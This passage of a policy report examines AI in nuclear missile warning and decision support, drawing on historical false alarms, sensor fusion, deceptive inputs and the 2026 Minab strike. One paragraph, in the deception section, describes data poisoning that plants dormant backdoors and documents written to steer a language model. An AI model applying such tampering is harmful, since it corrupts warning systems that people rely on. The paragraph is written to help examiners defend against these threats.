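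An examiner therefore has to know what prior a tool assumes and what its sources share, and neither is likely to appear on the screen. A machine-learning classifier can take its prior from the mix of examples used to train it. Because launches are rare, engineers may train it on equal numbers of launches and harmless events. Without a later correction, a tool with the error rates above would then report about 99.99% confidence in an alarm that, in the quiet period of the example, is real 1% of the time. Users can also introduce an error if the tool already allows for a crisis and they raise the figure again after reading the same intelligence.

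### Two kinds of sensor, and what they reported

The American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree is called dual phenomenology because the sensors work on different physical principles. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, but it produces no radar echo. Hart and Goldwater considered this cross-check fundamental to the system's design. Wainstein and colleagues record that supporters of the satellites wanted them partly because they promised perhaps 27 minutes of warning, compared with 15 from the northern radars, and partly because they would confirm or contradict the radar readings.

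Independent confirmation takes time, because radars detect an intercontinental missile several minutes after satellites do. A state that plans to launch on warning therefore has a reason to act on a warning from only one sensor.

Hart and Goldwater also published an unusually full count of the conferences held in response to the system's readings. Duty officers at four command posts dealt with odd readings in a missile display conference. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences, for harmless events and changes to the sensors, and 78 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 for possible threats. More senior officers joined a threat assessment conference four times in those eighteen months. The military had never convened a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

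Officers thus had to judge a possible threat nearly twice a week, and none was an attack. This gave them a good sense of the base rate, but it could also make them careless. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote after one of these episodes of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me", according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents.

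Real objects triggered two of the four senior conferences. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon misidentified a spent rocket body, close to falling out of orbit, as a submarine-launched missile. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training, and the projected path of one looked threatening. According to a White House memorandum in the National Security Archive that seems to describe the same evening, the conference ended five minutes after it began, once officers had worked out that the missiles would come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

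The other two began inside American computers. NORAD estimated that computers and communications equipment sent out false information only two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records before June 1980. These faults were rare compared with the thousands of stray detections, yet they caused half of the most serious alerts. One reason is probably that a computer fault can look like two thousand missiles, while a piece of debris looks like one.

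### Five false alarms

#### Thule, 1960

On 5 October 1960, days after an early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland began operating, the rising moon set off the highest alarm level at NORAD. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official account of the radar network, explains how the staff recognised the error. The radar swept the sky with two fans of pulses, one above the other. The detected object took 20 minutes to pass from the lower fan to the upper one, which was too slow for a missile, whose entire flight lasts about half an hour. The computer also predicted no impact points, and NORAD treated the alarm as false.

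Popular versions are more dramatic. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) describes signals of a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". Neither the official history's account of the alarm nor that of Wainstein and colleagues gives this figure. Wainstein and colleagues add that the bomber command, too, dismissed the warning. If a computer did produce the number, it shows how little a stated certainty means without a prior probability of attack.

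A modern classifier might have done no better that day, because the radar was new and had recorded few moonrises to train on. A program that compared the object's speed with a missile's, or checked an almanac for the time of moonrise, would have helped. The engineers instead stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer.

They soon had to make a similar change for satellites and orbiting debris, which were setting off alarms at both Thule and a second site in Clear, Alaska. Although the two radars were thousands of miles apart, they were not independent, because they worked in the same way and so produced the same kind of false alarm.

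#### The test data of 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. In *NORAD False Alarm*, a set of White House papers, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter's national security adviser. A test scenario had entered the live warning display, and the system had automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion because the simulation was part of a test of NORAD's computers and nobody could explain why it moved into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not replicate the exact failure.

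Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Direct lines from the sensors to the other command posts exposed the error. The NORAD display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites, which were also working, showed no launches. Brown wrote that officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed the inconsistencies within sixty seconds, and that the conference dismissed the threat in under six minutes.

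That is hard to reconcile with another National Security Archive publication, which reports that NORAD concluded that an "Attack Was Underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Brown was defending the system to the president, so the timing he gave warrants some caution.

An AI tool that took its data from the NORAD display would probably have made matters worse. Nobody has recordings of a real mass attack, so developers would have to train such a tool largely on simulations, and the display was showing a simulated attack. A tool that also had access to the direct sensor lines might have caught the mismatch faster than the officers did, but the officers needed only about a minute once they had those lines.

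A similar mix-up occurred during another test of the same computers, with a general supervising. An operator's mistake caused a satellite ground station in Australia to transmit test data as real data, according to a memorandum in the National Security Archive. The test team recognised the error, and the warning went no further than an internal conference.

#### The faulty chip of 1980

NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by constantly sending a filler message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980, a cheap chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

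At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number jumped. SAC's duty officer called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and then ordered the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens also showed an attack. Within minutes all the command posts had decided the data were wrong because, according to Hart and Goldwater, the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the posts were receiving different data.

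The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference triggered its own checklist, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was coming.

Three days later, engineers ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missile warnings recurred, and bomber crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, although a contractor's later analysis identified it as the cause. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by the audit office of Congress, blamed poor management and computers that did not suit the task. The chip cost 46 cents, but in testimony four years later GAO put the cost of correcting the chip, the test procedures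 and the test facilities at more than $16 million.

GAO also testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had been anywhere near nuclear war. They argued that people had judged the data correctly and that starting a bomber's engines is a long way from sending it to attack. Both accounts can be right, since GAO was describing what the forces did and the senators were describing what the forces might have done next. Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, was less reassured, arguing that officers might have been jumpier if the same false alert had come during a serious confrontation or alongside a Soviet missile test. The crisis rows of the table illustrate his point with numbers.

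Pattern-recognition software could have detected that the numbers made no sense, but NORAD adopted simpler fixes. It added an arithmetic check that detects altered messages, removed the missile counts from the filler message, and gave its staff their first display of what they were sending to everyone else. An examiner can verify fixes like these line by line. A language model that summarised incoming warnings for a senior officer might have done harm by turning random twos into a fluent account of an attack and hiding the disorder that revealed the error.

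#### Petrov, 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. By Petrov's account, the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. It later emerged that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the satellite's sensors.

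The ground radars could not have confirmed the launches at once, because missiles from the American Midwest would still have been far below their horizon. When enough time had passed, the radars detected nothing. Until then Petrov had only his own reasoning. He doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted a system that the military had hurried into service. In Bayesian terms, he judged a report of five missiles unlikely if an attack was real and fairly likely if the equipment was faulty. He later said that he had never been certain and had put the odds of a real attack at about even.

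AI could more plausibly have helped in this episode than in the others. A classifier trained on enough examples of sunlit cloud at unusual angles might have rejected the signal before it reached anyone. But the Soviet system was too new to have collected many examples, and warning systems most need such help when they are new. If the classifier had made the same mistake, Petrov would have faced a more sophisticated machine reporting the same top grade of confidence, and perhaps had less reason to distrust it. His argument about the five missiles concerned strategy, and a program that examines infrared images could not have made it.

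#### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 a large research rocket took off from an island in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a track that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm went up the chain of command. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous the episode was, and some suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated the danger.

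The radar worked properly and detected a real rocket that looked like a missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but an administrative failure kept the notice from reaching the radar crews. A tool that matched tracks to known missiles could have strengthened the false impression. Searching incoming diplomatic notices for planned launches might have prevented it, provided the tool had access to the right ministry's mail.

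### The case for AI in missile warning

Machine learning handles some of these errors well. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes the technology's potential benefits before turning to its dangers. Agahi reports that in January 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Such software would have had little trouble telling the slow-moving moon from a missile. Agahi covers the project only at the development stage, and its benefits depend on whether the software succeeds.

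Anyone assessing such a filter would need to know how many false tracks it removes and how many tracks of real missiles it removes with them. Suppose the filter in the invented example discards nine in ten false alarms but also one in twenty real detections. An alarm that gets through is still real about 9% of the time, almost the same as if the filter discarded no real detections. But the system now misses about 6 attacks in 100, up from 1. A developer who reported only the drop in false tracks would describe the improvement accurately but omit the increase in missed attacks.

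Agahi also suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. The older American satellites already did a version of this, but machine learning could make the comparison finer and better able to cope with cloud, viewing angle and glare. A match would still show only that a missile had taken off. On that evening in March 1980, the missiles really were Soviet submarine missiles, and what mattered was where they were going. Agahi similarly notes that a system good at detecting launches may lack the political and military context needed to determine whether a launch is a threat.

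A third use is to monitor the sensors for odd patterns that indicate a fault. An error here may do less damage than an error in judging an attack, as long as the tool only flags the pattern for a person to check. If it could exclude a sensor on its own, it might exclude the one that was right. The 1979 and 1980 faults arose in computers and communications equipment, so a monitor that covered only sensors would have missed both. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether controllers who were busy tracing stray data could have dealt with a real attack that followed it, and an enemy might plant such data deliberately.

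In his thesis *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, US Navy lieutenant Falcone (2019) considers detecting false positives one of the most natural early uses of machine learning. He compares it to software that reads medical scans and improves with each labelled image. The comparison slightly overstates the promise for missile warning, because hospitals produce scans of confirmed cancers every day, while no warning centre has recorded an attack. The case for using machine learning to reject ordinary clutter is therefore much stronger than the case for using it to recognise an attack.

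A summary of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* rates AI for decision support and reliable communications as relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, though it calls for more technical research. It also lists early warning as a possible use but does not include it in that rating.

The most ambitious plan comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the unit announced it wanted software to combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. A year earlier, Saltini and colleagues had made a similar prediction, that AI would combine sensor data to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster.

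### One model reading both sensors

A model that combines satellite and radar data can be more accurate than two separate systems. A faint heat source and a faint radar return might each fall below their own detection thresholds but together be strong evidence of a missile. A well-designed model could also account for conditions that tend to mislead both sensors. Combining the data would usually be the right choice if the only aim were to get the best single estimate.

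Confirmation, by contrast, is meant to catch errors in an estimate. A fault in the combined model, or poor training examples, could distort its results for both sensors at once. The screen might then show a satellite detection and a radar detection that appear to support each other, even though the same mistake produced both. In the invented example, if one false alarm in ten has such a common cause, an attack is only about 9% likely when the sensors agree. If every false alarm does, the likelihood is back to 1%, the same as with one sensor.

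Radar and satellite sensors work on different physical principles, but their reports can still be linked in subtle ways. After a satellite detection, software may direct the radar to the patch of sky where the missile should appear and lower the detection threshold there. This is a sensible way to find a real missile early, but it also means that brief noise that would have gone unnoticed a minute before now counts as confirmation. The radar's report is therefore no longer independent of the satellite's.

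During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, both kinds of sensor correctly showed no attack. The errors arose in the systems that processed the sensor data and sent the results to other command posts. A model that combined data from both kinds of sensor would occupy much the same position. Officers found the errors because they could compare NORAD's version with data that reached them directly from the sensors, without passing through NORAD. If those direct lines had fed into the same software, the warning system would still nominally have had dual phenomenology, but the officers would have had no independent data to check against.

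A single model therefore provides only one confirmation, however many sensors feed it, unless people can still get the satellite and radar reports by separate routes. NORAD's repairs after the June 1980 alerts suggest how to keep those routes separate. It moved to a backup computer with "completely different hardware and software", according to a Pentagon paper in the National Security Archive, and kept voice lines open between the command centres so that staff could quickly identify false displays. SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the bombers on any indication of attack, but new instructions required the officer, under most conditions, to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's first. Hart and Goldwater wanted to separate the organisations as well, with one command judging whether an attack was under way and another responsible for the response.

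Separate software is harder to achieve with machine learning than it was with the computers of 1980. Two companies could build different models but train both on the same library of past launches. An unfamiliar kind of glare or a new type of missile could then mislead both. An examiner would have to compare the training data as well as the code, and test whether the two models fail on the same examples. Keeping at least one route free of machine learning would be cruder but easier to check.

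A state could still display the combined model's estimate beside the separate reports as an additional opinion, but it would have to avoid treating a fast estimate as a substitute for waiting for the other sensors. In the first minutes after a submarine launches a missile, a satellite may have reported the launch before radar could detect anything. The model could already show a high probability of attack, based only on the satellite's evidence and a prior probability set for a crisis.

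## Inputs: scarce data, deception and AI hidden upstream

A decision aid that summarises intelligence or compares strike options draws on sensor readings, old reports, stored target lists and whatever its user typed. An error in any of these can lead to a wrong answer even when the software works as intended, so an examiner who checks only the software will miss it.

### What counts as an input

An input is anything that can change a tool's output. That includes training data, the examples from which a machine-learning model derives its rules. Lin (2025) points out that learning from data is another way of programming a computer. If a developer adds a thousand examples and retrains the model, the result is a different program, even though nobody has edited any code.

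| Input | Example | What an examiner should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Infrared recordings of past launches | How many examples are real? Who collected them, and who could have altered them? |
| Live sensor data | A heat source that a satellite has just detected | Does it resemble the training data? Could an opponent have produced it? Can staff see the raw reading? |
| Intelligence reports | An assessment of a rival's missile exercise | What did the author work from? Did software write or select any of it? |
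| Stored databases | A list of a rival's bases and their purposes | When did someone last check the entry? Would a correction made elsewhere reach it? |
| The operator's question | "Which units are preparing to attack?" | Does a neutral wording produce a different answer? Does anyone keep a record of the question? |
| Built-in assumptions | A rule that launchers leaving their base are a warning sign | Who chose it, and on what evidence? How much would the output change if it were wrong? |

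The operator's question and the built-in assumptions are easy to overlook because neither looks like data. The question in the table assumes that some unit is preparing to attack, and a language model may produce a list when the right answer is "none". The assumption about launchers can also mislead, because a state that fears a strike may move its launchers out of their base to protect them, and the tool would treat the move as a sign of attack.

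### Learning without real attacks

An AI system for detecting nuclear attacks would have no recorded attack to learn from. Dumbacher (2025), in the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, expects it to train on missile tests and space-tracking data, along with synthetic data, which computers generate to stand in for missing observations. A language model that advises on nuclear decisions would have even less to learn from. Shanahan notes that states have used nuclear weapons in conflict only twice, and that leaders may have seriously considered it in relatively few other crises. The model would also have to learn from war games, simulations and deterrence theory, and Shanahan urges great caution with anything it produces about using nuclear weapons.

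A model trained on test launches would face distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the data it receives in use. A test launch usually involves one missile from a known site, often on a date the testing country has announced. An attack might involve hundreds of missiles from silos and submarines, along with decoys and jamming. Engineers can correct for a wrong base rate in the training data, but not for unrealistic sensor readings, because nobody can measure what the sensors would show in an attack until one happens.

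The screen might show no sign of the shift. A typical classifier divides 100% among the labels it has learned, such as "missile", "aircraft", "fire" and "sunlit cloud", even when a rival introduces a weapon that fits none of them. If the new weapon's heat resembles an aircraft's slightly more than anything else in the training data, the display might read "aircraft, 96%". Engineers can add a check that measures how far a reading lies from the training examples and refers unusual ones to a person. In a real attack, though, almost every reading might be unusual, and staff could face hundreds of referrals within a few minutes.

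Simulated attacks depend on their designers' guesses about how many missiles an enemy would fire, from where and in what order. A model that recognises 99% of simulated attacks has learned those guesses, and testing it on more runs of the same simulator cannot show whether they are right. An examiner could partly check them by asking the developers to predict what the sensors will record at the next real test launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo, recommends evaluating AI systems on data relevant to their deployment, which could include highly sensitive military information. The most relevant data for recognising an attack would be sensor recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, and none exist, even in classified form.

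Dumbacher cites this scarcity of data, along with the risks of hallucination and false signals, as a reason to keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command. She would allow it only for work such as cybersecurity, business analytics and switching on backup power. Scarce data is a much weaker objection to a filter that only rejects ordinary clutter.

### Deception

An opponent can feed false signals to sensors, tamper with training data, or circulate fabricated video and audio. Armies used decoys and jamming long before AI, but machine learning systems also make mistakes that people would not. A classifier may rely on patterns too faint for a person to notice. Someone can alter those patterns to create an adversarial example, a picture that looks normal to an operator but gets the wrong label. Staff who can see the picture itself as well as the label have a chance of catching the error.

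An attacker can also tamper with a tool's training data before it enters service, which is called data poisoning. The Federation's memo warns that poisoned data or altered code can create a backdoor, a hidden flaw that stays dormant until a particular input appears. Ordinary tests can easily miss it because the testers don't know which input to try. Scarce data make tampering harder to spot, since there are few independent recordings to compare with a suspicious one. If a tool uses a language model to read outside documents, someone can also write a document to steer the model. The memo lists these threats but doesn't name a case in a nuclear system.

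Shanahan uses a broader term from the US National Academies, "corruption". It covers deliberate or accidental manipulation of an AI system's data, hardware or software that leads to missing, inaccurate or misleading results. An examiner can therefore ask how a tool would handle a false reading without first deciding whether an enemy or a careless technician caused it.

Deepfakes, which are fabricated or altered video, images or audio, have a longer public record. Dumbacher recalls one from 2022 that showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons, and another from 2023 that convinced some people that Vladimir Putin had declared full mobilisation. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a more targeted attempt, in which someone imitated the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to get information from his counterparts. In *2026 will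 be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, Lyu (2025) writes that fakes improved far more during 2025 than even many experts had expected.

A deepfake is more likely to distort the context in which officials interpret an alarm than to trigger the alarm itself, because a fake video cannot produce a radar echo. When the American system detects a threat, Dumbacher explains, officials may also check foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and news reports. If they had already seen a fake declaration of war, they could consider an attack more likely and mistake a false alarm for a real one. A president might see the fake on a phone before any analyst had examined it. Dumbacher names no case in which a deepfake changed a nuclear alert.

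The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) introduced two articles on this danger. Lin describes three hypothetical scenarios in which AI contaminates intelligence and disrupts signals between nuclear states. Polina Sinovets examines a real episode from October 2022. She argues that Moscow's disinformation about a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material, risked war between Russia and NATO.

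Deepfakes can also make people doubt genuine evidence. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* discusses the "liar's dividend", the advantage a liar gains when people can dismiss any inconvenient evidence as fake. In a nuclear crisis, officials might disbelieve a rival leader's genuine assurance that a launch was only a test.

Dumbacher wants participants in critical conference calls to consider only "verified and unaltered data". Taken literally, this would exclude most satellite data, because software processes the images before anyone sees them. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde (2025) argues for institutional rather than digital safeguards against deepfakes, which seems more workable. For example, a government could check a leader's alleged statement through an embassy or hotline before including it in a briefing. That takes time, and a state that plans to launch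 on warning may not have enough.

### Old records and the Minab strike

A record can also become wrong by going out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The attack involved an old database entry, a rushed schedule and an AI-enabled tool that combines data, though it did not involve nuclear command.

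The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, but commercial satellite images show that the site had changed long before the strike. Walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings were visible in 2018. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding.

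Most of what is known about the American side comes from anonymous officials. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command, which conducted the attack, had created the target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two sources also told Reuters (2026) that old targeting data might be to blame. According to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

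The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a report that targeting officials relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the satellite record, because images from around 2019 should have shown the new walls and the pitch. Either the images were older than reported, or officials failed to recognise what they showed.

The investigation's report could settle such questions, but the United States has not released it or publicly accepted responsibility. In October 2026 Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force its release.

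There is less agreement about AI's part in the error. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs to help plan and coordinate operations. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign. That does not show that Maven caused the error. Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

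Other accounts put more weight on human decisions. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, but that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This account and the claim that staff were waiting for Maven to flag old data can both be true only if the alerts came from different software or reached different people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

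Newspaper reports that excessive reliance on AI contributed to the strike do not independently confirm one another. The Hindustan Times, the Free Press Journal and the Straits Times all attribute the claim to one Bloomberg investigation, and the Los Angeles Times account closely matches it. Agahi presents the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. Strong evidence indicates that the intelligence was not verified, but no public finding shows that an AI-generated assessment selected the school.

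The officials also described failures that better software might not have fixed. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven reduced hours of work on target lists to several minutes. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian protection reviewed the site.

US Strategic Command's library of strike options also depends on records of what is at each location. An examiner should check that the screen shows when someone last verified each entry and that corrections in one system reach all the others. The staff must also know who is responsible for finding outdated entries. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter. These may catch errors, but only if the staff know exactly what the software checks.

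### AI use before a report reaches nuclear command

AI could influence a nuclear decision even if a government kept it out of every NC3 system. Shanahan starts from the premise that AI tools outside NC3 shape military and intelligence assessments. He adds that those assessments shape nuclear decisions, and that leaders may not know AI was involved.

The premise about tools outside NC3 is hard to dispute. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, already uses AI to generate some of its intelligence, according to Dumbacher. Semafor reports that Maven takes in some data from language models. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work away from the company Anthropic. Such work was therefore already under way. In *Pentagon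 launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, Lawrence (2026) describes a pilot program that will extend AI to the classification and handling of sensitive documents.

How much those assessments influence a nuclear decision depends on the time available. If a leader has only minutes, intelligence reports mainly affect how suspicious everyone already is when the alarm sounds. In a crisis that lasts for weeks, they may determine which forces go on alert and which options planners prepare. Even Dumbacher's restrictions would allow AI to influence nuclear decisions in this way. She thinks AI could help intelligence officers compare pictures of bombers parked on an airfield from one day to the next, and nuclear planners would want to know about any change.

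The claim that leaders may be unaware of AI's role has the least public evidence. Shanahan says AI outputs may enter nuclear planning "sometimes without explicit attribution", but he gives no example. The geospatial agency labels its machine-generated reports, but an aide can easily drop the label when reducing a report to one line for a president. Leaders may also know that a tool uses AI but misunderstand what it has checked, as some staff reportedly did before the Minab strike.

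Leaders cannot question AI's influence on the assessments they receive if they don't know about it, and Shanahan warns that a real crisis may leave no time to ask. He wants governments to study these influences now, from the most likely to the most dangerous. His premises do not show that AI makes the assessments worse, and a machine summary may sometimes be more accurate than a tired analyst's.

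### Whether disclosure would help

Shanahan would at least require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. One objection is that this use will soon be too common for a label to be of much use. An analyst might use a language model to translate a phrase, search an archive or tidy a paragraph, and each would count as "any use". An officer can look more closely at the labeled reports if there are 3 in every 100, but will probably stop noticing the label if there are 97.

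This objection shows that a simple yes-or-no label would not work, but more detailed disclosure would still be useful. Using AI to correct a report's spelling is usually harmless, but using it to choose which 12 of 400 reports an analyst reads can change the conclusion, even if the analyst writes every word. A useful record would list the sources, the model and its version, and the task, and show whether a person had checked the result against the originals. The model's name matters because the Pentagon can replace one company's models with another's within months. If someone later finds a flaw in one model, the record will show which reports it may have affected.

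Few people could read such records during a crisis, but software could use them to count how many separate original sources support a claim and keep the details available for anyone who wants to check.

### Three reports from one summary

Suppose an intelligence officer asks a language model to summarise twelve field reports about a rival's missile forces. According to one report, several launchers have left their base for an annual exercise. The summary includes their departure but omits the exercise.

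A defence intelligence analyst uses the summary in a warning note, and a regional command includes it in a daily update. An allied intelligence service receives it too, has software translate it, and sends back its own report. The adviser who briefs the national leader now has three differently worded reports from three organisations, and writes that three sources confirm the launchers have dispersed. A record of origins would look like this:

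| Document | Made from | AI's part | Did anyone check the field reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine summary | Field reports 1 to 12 | Wrote the summary | No |
| Defence intelligence note | Machine summary | None | No |
| Regional command update | Machine summary | None | No |
| Allied report | Machine summary | Translated the summary | No |

The second column shows that all three reports trace back to the machine summary. Their agreement therefore adds almost no evidence, just as two sensors with a shared fault cannot confirm each other. The adviser can also use the record to see which field reports to open, and report 7 explains why the launchers moved. A simple label might not have revealed the problem, because the defence note and the regional update were themselves written without AI. The disclosure has to stay with the material each time someone reuses it.

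Allies and intelligence agencies may refuse to reveal their sources. They could give each source a code number, which would let others see that two reports share a source without identifying it. If they refuse even that, the adviser should treat the report as possibly sharing a source with the others. The record would also be incomplete if someone retyped a passage without noting where it came from. If three analysts had each asked the same model to summarise the same twelve field reports, the record would list three separate summaries, and the adviser would have to notice that they came from the same model and reports.

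## Recommendations: what machine advice adds, omits and favours

Accurate inputs do not guarantee good advice, because the user or the software has to decide what they mean and what to do about them. Some decision aids leave all of these judgements to the user, while others make most of them before the user looks at the screen. An examiner needs to know which ones the software makes.

### From a signal to a recommendation

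A decision aid can output anything from a raw reading to a single recommended action. The table shows six kinds of output for an invented case, a heat source over a rival's missile field. Each output contains more judgement than the one above it.

| Output | What the user sees | Judgement that passes to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed signal | A bright spot on a map, with its time and strength | What is strong enough to show |
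| Labelled signal | "Missile launch" | What the object is |
| Assessment of intent | "Hostile" | Why someone launched it |
| List of options | Four possible responses | Which responses deserve attention |
| Ranked list | The same four, best first | What the leader wants to achieve, and at what risk |
| Single recommendation | "Send the bombers to other airfields now" | Which alternatives the leader can do without seeing |

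The American system already produces labels and lists of options, and Saltini and colleagues expect later AI tools to recommend courses of action within moments.

Labels are much easier to check than rankings. Engineers can compare a label with known launches, but no ranking is correct until somebody decides what matters most. An early step such as labelling can also have a large effect, because a president who has just read "hostile" has probably begun to think about retaliation, even if the tool has offered no options.

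A screen might read "launch detected, 92% confidence, hostile". "Launch detected" is close to a description. The software had to judge that the heat it detected looked like a rocket plume, but radar will soon either pick up a missile or fail to.

The number is harder to interpret because the screen doesn't show what it refers to. It might be the chance that the object is a missile, the chance of an attack, or a raw score that isn't a probability. If the tool puts the chance of a launch at 92%, and half of all launches in such circumstances would be attacks, the chance of an attack is 46%. An officer in a hurry could easily mistake the 92% for the chance of an attack.

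The word "hostile" goes beyond description because it is a claim about somebody's purpose, which no sensor measures. A projected impact point on an American base would be strong evidence of an attack, but it would not show whether the warhead was nuclear, or whether the rival's leader had ordered the launch or a crew had acted alone. A better display would read: "Heat source at a known missile base, 14:02. In tests, 92% of similar readings were missiles. Impact area unknown. Radar contact possible from 14:09. Intent not assessed." This takes longer to read, but staff can check every part of it.

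### Steering a decision without giving an order

A leader can only choose among the options that somebody thinks of, and a missing option is hard to notice because nothing on the screen is false. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to choose from fixed answers to questions about nuclear policy, then repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" added. The models chose the new answer in 12 of 64 responses about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 of those arms-control responses proposed cooperating on certain conditions, an option missing from the original list, which offered only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate".

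A president whose list contains three strikes and "do nothing" faces the same problem. Examiners could look for gaps in the tool's list by asking experienced planners to write down their own options before seeing it. If several planners suggest a private message to the rival and the tool never does, the developers should explain the omission.

The order of a list matters too. Leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The essay notes that many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the frantic early days, and that later discussion eliminated them. A tool that lists options within seconds may supply the first ideas leaders hear.

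The wording of a recommendation can favour one option without changing any facts. "Waiting an hour could mean losing 300 missiles" and "waiting an hour would leave 900 warheads safe at sea" might both be true of the same forces, but the first makes waiting sound more dangerous than the second does.

To rank options, a tool also needs a criterion for scoring them. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, suggests that a commander might ask a model which strike is most likely to end a conflict and which is most likely to provoke a full-scale nuclear response. The same strike may be the answer to both questions. In this invented example, a strike's score is the chance that the fighting stops minus a weight multiplied by the chance of a full-scale nuclear response.

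| Option | Chance that fighting stops | Chance of full-scale nuclear response | Score with a weight of 10 | Score with a weight of 15 | Score with a weight of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and use the hotline | 35% | 0.3% | 32 | 30.5 | **29** |
| Conventional strike | 40% | 0.6% | 34 | **31** | 28 |
| Limited nuclear strike | 55% | 2% | **35** | 25 | 15 |

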